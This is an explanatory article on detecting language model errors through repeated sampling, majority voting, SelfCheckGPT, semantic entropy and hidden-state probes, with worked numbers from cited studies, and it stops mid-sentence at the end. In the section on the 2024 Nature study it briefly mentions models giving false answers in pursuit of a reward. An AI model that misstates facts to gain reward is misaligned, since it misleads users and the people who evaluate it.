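# Self-consistency checks and ground-truth verification of language model outputs

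## What does it mean to check an answer against itself or against the truth?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on the text before it. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so errors are hard to spot from style alone. Researchers have developed two broad ways of finding them. One is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The other is to compare an answer with something outside the model, such as a reference answer, the document being summarised, the original text of a translation, or a test that runs the code the model wrote.

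The ground truth is whatever determines whether an answer is right, independently of the model that gave it. Agreement among a model's own answers is evidence about the model, but whether it is also evidence about the world depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Comparing the answers reveals errors when the model guesses differently each time, but not when it repeats the same mistake.

### How a model produces an answer

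Before a model can compute anything, an encoder has to turn the input into a form the model can work with. For text the encoder is a tokenizer, which cuts the question into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. The model then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the formula that converts these scores into probabilities:

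$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of token more varied. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, a customer-service model has four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top candidate has a probability of 64% and the runner-up 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top candidate's probability to 87%. Raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 45% and gives the last candidate, almost impossible before, a probability of about 8%. The order of the four never changes, so if the top candidate is wrong, a lower temperature makes the model repeat the mistake more often.

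A sample is one complete answer drawn at random from the model's distribution over answers to a fixed input. Two samples may differ only in wording, or they may diverge at an early token and end up very different, because the model samples each token based on the ones before it. The same is true of models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, since the reasoning is also made of sampled tokens.

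At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead choose the highest-scoring token every time. The same question should then give the same answer, and often it does. Exceptions occur because computers round intermediate results, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a difference in the last digit can change the chosen token when the two best scores are nearly equal. The research company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), considers varying server load the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent output. In measurements from *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect was large for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near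 0 or 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tasks still varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Repeated runs at temperature zero are a poor substitute for samples drawn at a higher temperature. They mostly test whether rounding differences change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, so their agreement is little evidence of how the model spreads its probability over different answers.

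Users of several leading models can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that any non-default temperature returns an error from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects to many models, advises on its *gpt 6 astra* page leaving the setting out because OpenAI rejects it. Users can still ask such a model the same question ten times, but they can't use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

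### Internal and external checks

An internal check uses only the model's own outputs, probabilities or hidden states (the intermediate arrays of numbers from which the model computes its scores). An external check uses evidence from outside the model.

Self-consistency, the internal check most relevant to this subject, is agreement in meaning between several samples for the same input. The term also refers to a method that draws several samples and takes the majority answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the principle behind it, that varied answers suggest uncertainty and matching answers suggest confidence. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this principle as an assumption, and it can fail. If the model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, which is called a self-consistent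 error, a check that looks for disagreement won't detect it.

Sampled answers must be compared by meaning, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the probability of a particular string of tokens reflects both uncertainty about the answer and the many ways to phrase it. Researchers therefore often check whether one sample entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true as well, and they train separate models to detect this. Semantic entropy uses these comparisons to measure how widely samples spread over different meanings, and it is zero when all the samples mean the same thing.

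Sampling several answers is only one way to check an answer against the model itself. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 scores meant to show how unsure a model is. The simplest multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Some use the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, and some measure how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of a fitted set of examples. *Trust in One Round* (2026) proposes a score based on how the hidden states change from token to token within a single answer, so it needs no further samples. One can also ask the model whether its answer is correct, but research reviewed in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* found models overconfident when they put their confidence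 into words.

Ordinary users cannot get many of these scores. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, though according to the same thread GPT-5.1 still returned some. When a provider withholds probabilities and hidden states, users can still compare the text of repeated samples. Agnimo and colleagues call methods that need only text "black-box" and the others "white-box". The distinction concerns what the checker can read. Comparing ten samples is as internal a check as reading the hidden states, because neither uses outside evidence.

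Several familiar checks fall between the two kinds, including those that use a judge, which is a language model asked to rate or verify an output. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer and sees only that answer, the check is internal. A different model may catch errors the first one missed because its training was different, but its verdict still has no outside evidence behind it, and two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. If the judge is given a reference answer or the source document, the evidence is external, though a fallible model still does the comparing.

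Back-translation also mixes the two kinds of check. It converts an output back into the language or form of the input and compares the result with the original. The original text is external evidence, but a model, often the same one, usually does the conversion back. The round trip may therefore hide a misreading made in producing the output, or add a new error.

Tests and reference answers are the most external checks, provided they don't come from the model itself. A test runs a program and compares its result with the required one, regardless of the model's confidence. But if the model also wrote the test, the required result depends on the model's own understanding of the task, and only the execution is external. Reference answers can have a similar weakness. In one of the question sets that Agnimo and colleagues used, a language model had written both the questions and the reference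 answers from Wikipedia pages, and a second model decided whether each new answer matched. The outside evidence came from Wikipedia, but it reached the check only through those two models.

### Three standards of correctness

An external check also requires deciding what "correct" means, and three standards are common. An answer may have to be true of the world. It may have to be faithful to a source, saying only what the source supports, whether or not the source is true. Or it may have to preserve the meaning of the input, as a translation or paraphrase does.

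*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to its source. The text supplied to a model gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year. That answer would help someone who wanted the date but misinform someone who wanted to know what the text said.

The choice of check depends on whether an output must only be faithful to its input or must also preserve its meaning. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes faithfulness as consistency with the input, a criterion long used to judge translation. A summary can leave out nine tenths of an article and still be faithful, but a translation that did the same would be useless. A faithful output has to follow from its input, and for the output to preserve meaning, the input must also follow from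 it. A detector that checks only for unsupported additions will therefore miss an omitted clause.

The usual word for unsupported output is "hallucination", but studies define its subtypes differently, so the labels don't reliably show which standard a study applied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it adds something the source neither supports nor refutes. Its example of an extrinsic hallucination is a claim about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, added to a summary of an article on an Ebola vaccine. Agnimo and colleagues adopt definitions that make the same addition intrinsic, because the supplied text does not support it, and that reserve "extrinsic" for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training.

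### How to measure a check

Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 questions, draws several samples for each, and then checks the model's main answer to each question against a reference answer. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measures work.

| | Samples disagree (flagged) | Samples unanimous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right answers | 100 | 700 | 800 |
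| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The check flags every answer on which the samples disagree. Its recall is the share of all errors it catches, 120 of 200, or 60%. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 120 of 220, or about 55%. Its false-positive rate is the share of right answers it flags, 100 of 800, or 12.5%.

A user is likely to want to know how far to trust an answer on which all the samples agree, and these figures don't show that directly. Of the 780 unanimous answers, 80 are wrong, or 10.3%. The error rate without the check was 20%, so accepting only unanimous answers roughly halves it, but also sets aside 100 correct answers.

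That 10.3% also depends on how hard the questions were. If the model got half of its answers wrong instead of a fifth, with the same recall and false-positive rate, about 31% of the unanimous answers would be errors. If it got only one answer in twenty wrong, the figure would fall to 2.3%. A check that performed well on easy questions can therefore leave many more errors behind on difficult ones.

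Most detectors give a graded score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In 52.5% of the table's pairs of wrong and right answers, only the wrong answer has disagreeing samples, and another 42.5% of pairs tie. The AUROC is therefore about 0.74, well above chance, even though the check misses two errors in five. A finer measure of disagreement would not catch the missed errors, because the 80 unanimous errors and the 700 unanimous right answers all have the lowest possible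 score, and a threshold low enough to flag those errors would flag every answer.

A respectable AUROC can also have a trivial cause, such as answer length. Agnimo and colleagues worked with three small open-weight models from 2023, and one of their tasks was to detect statements that a supplied text did not support. For the largest model, Llama-2-13B, answer length predicted unfaithful answers with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores. The share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count was barely better than guessing.

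In the same experiments, when the researchers kept the model and changed the task, the ranking of the 46 scores from best to worst hardly carried over. The average agreement between rankings was 0.09 to 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. Most scores did better than chance at finding wrong short answers to factual questions, but most did little better than chance at finding answers unfaithful to a supplied text. Larger and newer models may behave differently, but an AUROC measured against one of the three standards of correctness is weak evidence of how the same detector will do against another.

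## How do checks based on repeated sampling work?

Agreement between samples is informative when a model that lacks the answer could give many different wrong ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" most of the probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so one sample might say "carpenter" and the next "lawyer". The model gives an answer even when it lacks the right one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives the usual explanation, that training rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

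Suppose a model always answers half of a set of questions correctly and, for the other half, picks at random from 100 equally likely answers. Two random picks match 1% of the time, so if two sampled answers to a question match, the chance that the model was guessing falls from 50% to about 1%. On yes-or-no questions, two random picks match half the time, so a match lowers that chance only to about 33%.

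A model can lean towards one answer without good grounds for it, so its guesses may agree even across many samples. If it answers yes nine times out of ten, ten samples are unanimous about 35% of the time. If its guesses behaved like tosses of a fair coin, all ten would match only about once in 512 tries.

### Majority voting over reasoning paths

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this idea to problems that take several steps. Their method starts from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples placed before the question lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The procedure has three steps:

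1. Give the model the worked examples (eight for arithmetic) and the question.
2. Draw a number of samples, 40 in the main experiments, each with its own reasoning.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, ignore the reasoning, and choose the answer that occurs most often.

If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and there are $m$ samples, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

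where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model chose the highest-scoring token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Correct reasoning can follow different steps to the same answer, but mistakes usually produce a variety of answers.

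The right answer can win the vote with a minority of the samples. If 40% of samples are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, the right answer is far ahead. If there are only two possible answers, the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. A vote among 11 samples would then be right only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was 6.3 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 3.0 points on a task about whether a coin still shows heads after several flips. These smaller gains fit the argument, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the model already got 88% of the coin questions right. Voting can't help when the model has almost no chance of finding the answer. A smaller model that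 scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words still scored 0% after 40 samples.

Agreement on a yes-or-no answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is correct. In one StrategyQA example, the model had to decide whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sample correctly answered "no" after comparing population figures that Wang and colleagues acknowledge were not exactly right.

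Weighting each vote by the probability of its sample made almost no difference, because the samples had similar probabilities after adjustment for length. Wang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the samples were more often correct, so that share also serves as a confidence score.

Gains from voting have been smaller on newer models, which start from a higher accuracy. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) drew ten samples per question on six sets of short-answer questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 77.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 81.4% to 82.7% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

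### SelfCheckGPT

A majority vote needs answers short enough to match exactly. Two samples of a biography will almost never match word for word, and each may mix true and false statements. Manakul and colleagues therefore scored each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage at temperature 0, then 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.

In the most accurate version of their method, a language model reads one sentence from the first passage together with one of the 20 others, and answers whether the second text supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average over the $N$ sampled passages:

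$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^{n}$$

If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence in the first passage that gives a birthplace, the sentence scores 0.75. A passage that omits the birthplace raises the score as much as one that names a different town, so a true detail that few samples mention can look invented.

Four other versions differ only in how they compare the sentence with the samples. One uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each sampled passage is to contradict the sentence. Another turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the sampled passages lead to the same answers. A third measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. The simplest finds the sentence's rarest word across all the passages, assuming that a name or date found in only one passage is probably wrong.

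The researchers labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 passages by hand and found at least some error in 73% of them. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A random detector would score 73 because 73% of the sentences contain errors. The yes-or-no version scored 93.4, the entailment version 92.5 and the rarest-word version 85.6, while the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. GPT-3's high error rate makes these figures look better than they are. When the task was to pick out the accurate sentences, where a random detector would score 27, the yes-or-no version scored 67.1.

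In the same study, Manakul and colleagues compared sampling with outside evidence by replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The yes-or-no version then scored 73.1 at finding accurate sentences, and its correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 with the samples to 0.86 with the paragraph. The rarest-word version got worse because a single paragraph contains too few words to show which ones are unusual.

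### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. To calculate it, they first draw several samples from the model. An entailment model then sorts the samples into clusters, placing two together only if each entails the other. Finally, a formula converts the cluster sizes into a single number.

Entailment must hold in both directions because one answer may be more specific than another. "He was born in May 1950" entails "he was born in 1950", but not the reverse. The comparison must also include the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues checked the clustering on answers they had labelled by hand and found it correct for 92.7% of them on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

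The semantic entropy of a question $x$ is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning $c$. If the token probabilities are available, this is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. If they aren't, the share of samples in the cluster can stand in for it.

Suppose that six of ten samples name one city, three name another and one names a third. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, the entropy is

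$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

If all ten samples name the same city, there is one cluster with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten name different cities, the entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The score applies to the question as a whole, so the answer that six samples gave and the answer that only one gave get the same score. The calculation also doesn't depend on which city is correct.

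Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, and found that the samples varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. On trivia questions, ten samples contained 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On questions about a supplied paragraph, the figures were closer, at 1.27 and 1.77. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the paragraph questions. Counting the clusters gave only 0.79 and 0.66, so the relative sizes of the clusters matter as well as their number.

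### The *Nature* study of 2024

The *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of semantic entropy. The researchers tested six open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

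For each question, the researchers sampled one answer at temperature 0.1 to judge whether the model was right, and ten at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers entailed each other. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from token probabilities without clustering scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687.

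Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, false answers given in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong. The AUROC still counts these errors, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The figure for all errors is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

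Results on recent models have been weaker. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested standard semantic entropy on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of tasks. They used different tasks and compared answers by numerical similarity instead of entailment, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Choices that change the score

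More samples give a more accurate picture of how the model's answers are distributed. An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from ten samples about 35% of the time, and from 20 samples about 12% of the time. A small sample also makes the score coarse. If the score is an entropy calculated from sample counts, its lowest value above zero with ten samples is 0.33 nats, which occurs when they split nine to one, so a user can't set a threshold that separates finer degrees of doubt.

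The benefit of drawing more samples shrinks quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten, which give most of the gain from voting. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 and got the best results on average with ten, although the best number varied by task.

Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, which reveals more of the model's alternative answers, but it also makes more of the samples wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling mattered little. In the 2026 experiments, the best setting depended on the type of question. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both the spread of meanings and the token probabilities. Between temperatures 0.5 and 1.2, its AUROC fell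 from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several facts.

The clustering rule determines which differences between samples count as disagreement. Mutual entailment can be too strict a rule. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

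A loose rule causes the opposite error. Pawar and colleagues converted each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped two samples if their similarity exceeded a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Two readings of a handwritten cheque that differ by one digit can be nearly identical on this measure. On the cheques, standard semantic entropy for GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of exactly 0.50. A score that used the degrees of similarity directly, without clustering, reached 0.77 on the same samples, so the clustering had discarded useful differences between them. This remedy isn't reliable, however, since the same score reached only 0.58 on cheques read by GPT-4.1-mini.

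Another refinement allows for meanings that haven't turned up yet. Pawar and colleagues describe a correction by McCabe and colleagues that uses the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method for guessing how many kinds of thing a sample has missed. If $N$ samples form $K$ clusters, and $n_1$ of the clusters contain only one sample, the estimated number of meanings is

$$\hat{K} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}$$

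For the clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the formula gives 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of 3. If every cluster has only one sample, the formula divides by zero, so the method instead uses an estimate based on the similarities between samples. If all ten samples share one meaning, then $K$ is 1, $n_1$ is 0 and the estimate stays at 1, so the correction doesn't affect unanimous answers. On GPT-5.4, the full correction never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01, and it lowered the AUROC on one small set of tasks.

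Another method searches for the missing meanings instead of estimating them. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers sampling towards answers with different meanings, and reports better detection of wrong answers on several sets of questions with free-form answers. This search finds little if the model has no plausible alternative to a wrong answer.

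Long answers need more preparation, because two correct biographies may cover different parts of a life. Even resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work well, since one sample may continue with the person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers calculated the entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over that claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. The method depends on the model that splits the text and writes the questions, and a badly chosen question can produce disagreement unrelated to the claim.

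### What the checks cost

The table gives the number of model calls per question or passage. The numbers of comparisons are calculated from the study designs.

| Method | Study | Answers generated | Calls to compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Wang and colleagues | 40, or 5 to 10 for most of the gain | None |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no version | Manakul and colleagues | 1 + 20 | About 160 for eight sentences |
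| SelfCheckGPT, rarest-word version | Manakul and colleagues | 1 + 20 | None |
| Semantic entropy, short answer | Farquhar and colleagues | 1 + 10 | 18 if all samples agree, up to 90 if none do |
| Semantic entropy, long answer | Farquhar and colleagues | 1, then 3 per question about each claim | Up to 12 per question, plus calls to split the text and write the questions |

Some calls take more computation than others. An entailment check needs only a one-word reply, and Kuhn and colleagues used a model so small that a comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Manakul and colleagues recommend their entailment version for practical use because it performs almost as well as the yes-or-no version with much less computation. They also found that four samples ranked whole passages nearly as well as 20, which reduces the yes-or-no checks from about 160 to 32.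 *SelfCheck-Eval* has a module that extends the rarest-word approach by counting words of very similar meaning together, also without further calls to a language model.

Oh and Lee reduced the time needed to find the majority among long answers. They add six trained marker tokens to the end of each sample and use the model's hidden states at those tokens as a summary of the sample's meaning. A program then picks the sample whose summary is most similar to the others. This added at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate ten samples. An earlier method, in which the model reads all ten samples and picks the most consistent one, added between 7% and 18%. The new method requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't reduce the time needed to generate the samples, which is likely to be most of the total time for models that write long chains of reasoning.

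Another way to reduce computation is to run the more demanding check only on some questions. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) chose between detectors that needed more or less computation based on features of the input, which cut total computation by a factor of about 1.7. The tests used small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and five samples per question. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.64, and semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a lighter check of this kind would still need testing on the model it is meant to monitor.

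Where a provider returns token probabilities, a check can use them as a second signal without drawing more samples. Pawar and colleagues combined the average uncertainty over individual tokens with the variation in the model's average confidence between samples. For GPT-5.4, the provider returned only the probability of the chosen token, so they could use only the variation between samples. This score still had a higher AUROC than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets of tasks, ranging from 0.56 to 0.81. Each set contained between 30 and 200 examples, too few to rank the methods with confidence.

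## How many errors does repeated sampling miss?

Self-consistent errors limit repeated sampling more when they are common and when nothing else about the model's output reveals them.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these errors in nine open-weight models released in 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Each model first answered every question at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 70B compared the answers with the reference answers. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment model to check whether all 16 answers meant the same. If they did, the error counted as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent.

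Requiring all 15 samples to match is strict. An error that the model makes 95% of the time would meet this requirement in only 46% of cases. With ten samples, the same error would be unanimous in 60% of cases, so a ten-sample check would miss some errors that count as inconsistent here. The low temperature makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong token a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples contain it rises from about 4% to 40%. The number of self-consistent errors therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model.

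Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. In a hypothetical example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the larger model makes half as many errors, but repeated sampling misses half of them instead of a quarter. The self-consistent errors may not be on the same questions, because a larger model may correct some of them and repeat other wrong answers more consistently.

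### Other detectors on the same errors

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built two collections with equal numbers of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one collection and all inconsistent errors in the other. They added the same number of right answers to both.

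Semantic entropy used ten samples at temperature 0.5. Another detector used the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. A third showed the model its own answer and used the probability it assigned to "true". The last was a probe, a small neural network trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

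| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) |
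| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.86 (0.81–0.93) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |

The low figure for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If 15 samples all mean the same, ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too, and their entropy will be zero, the lowest possible score. A self-consistent error can therefore at best tie with a unanimous right answer, and it scores lower than any right answer on which the samples vary. The AUROC should be 0.5 or slightly less. Two of the eight results are a little higher, so a few of these errors must have had an entropy above zero.

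The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't determine them. The score for token probability fell the most, from 0.75 to 0.56, which is unsurprising because an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. The model's rating of its own answer also became less reliable. The same-set probe held up best, so the hidden states still differ between many repeated errors and right answers. But it had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of error that appeared in the test. When the training examples came from the other question set, its average dropped to 0.75.

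These figures also help explain why one method's scores can differ so much between studies. If the right answers are comparable, the AUROC for all errors is the average of the two figures, weighted by the share of errors of each kind. For semantic entropy, that gives 0.78 if a quarter of the errors are self-consistent, 0.67 if half are, and 0.57 if three quarters are. A growing share of self-consistent errors could therefore account for part of the drop between the *Nature* study and the 2026 tests on GPT-5.4.

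### Reading the answer with a second model

Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have been right, but it may also have given a different wrong answer or varied between several. The figure comes from one pair of models, which differ greatly in size.

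Tan and colleagues used this difference to build what they call a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything itself. The researchers train a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states and combine its score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ from the first model's probe:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, by testing different values on separate examples. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set.

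The researchers compared four verifiers on SciQ answers from Qwen2.5 7B. A probe on that model's own hidden states scored 0.825. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.813 alone, and the two together scored 0.845. With Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, the combined score was 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B it was 0.869, and the best weight was 1, which ignores the 7B model's hidden states. For these errors, the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer had no special value. Those of another model processing the same text were about as useful, and those of a much larger model were more useful.

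This method needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas sampling from a second model would require 10 to 20 extra answers, but it requires access to hidden states and a collection of answers already marked right or wrong. Those marks came from reference answers, so the detector's training relied on external evidence, although the detector uses none when it scores a new answer.

### Newer models and other tasks

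The closest comparison for newer models is the study by Pawar and colleagues, which covers GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their seven sets of tasks include questions about finance and law, ambiguous questions, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, handwritten cheques, and summaries of invented financial texts. For most tests they drew ten samples at temperature 1.

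Among the queries that produced a hallucination, the share whose samples all fell into one meaning cluster ranged from 39% on the ambiguous questions to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, so its recall is at most 61% on the ambiguous questions and 1% on the summaries, unless the user sets a threshold so low that it flags every answer.

Raising the temperature breaks up only some of these clusters. On the questions that combine facts, 89% of queries produced a single cluster at the lower end of the temperatures tested, and 79% still did at 1.2.

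However, the 99% can't be read as a rate of self-consistent errors. As with the cheques, grouping by numerical similarity can put summaries that differ in a single name or amount in the same group. Pawar and colleagues designed the source texts to contain confusable names and nearby figures, which makes this kind of error likely. On GPT-5.4's summaries, a score that used the degrees of similarity without clustering had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples did vary in ways related to the errors, and clustering hid that variation. On GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, the same score reached only 0.47. The labels may also have raised the 99%. GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and a summary counted as wrong if either judgement reported an error, so some of the "errors" may be correct summaries.

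Token probabilities can expose some errors even when all the samples fall into one cluster. In one question about finance, the expected answer was 15 December 2022, but the model answered 15 December 2021. Semantic entropy can't detect such a mistake if every sample repeats it, but the model may still have given the year token a low probability. On the cheques, a small gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for a digit could show that the model nearly chose the other one.

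The score that Pawar and colleagues built from token probabilities, which they call TopK, has this formula:

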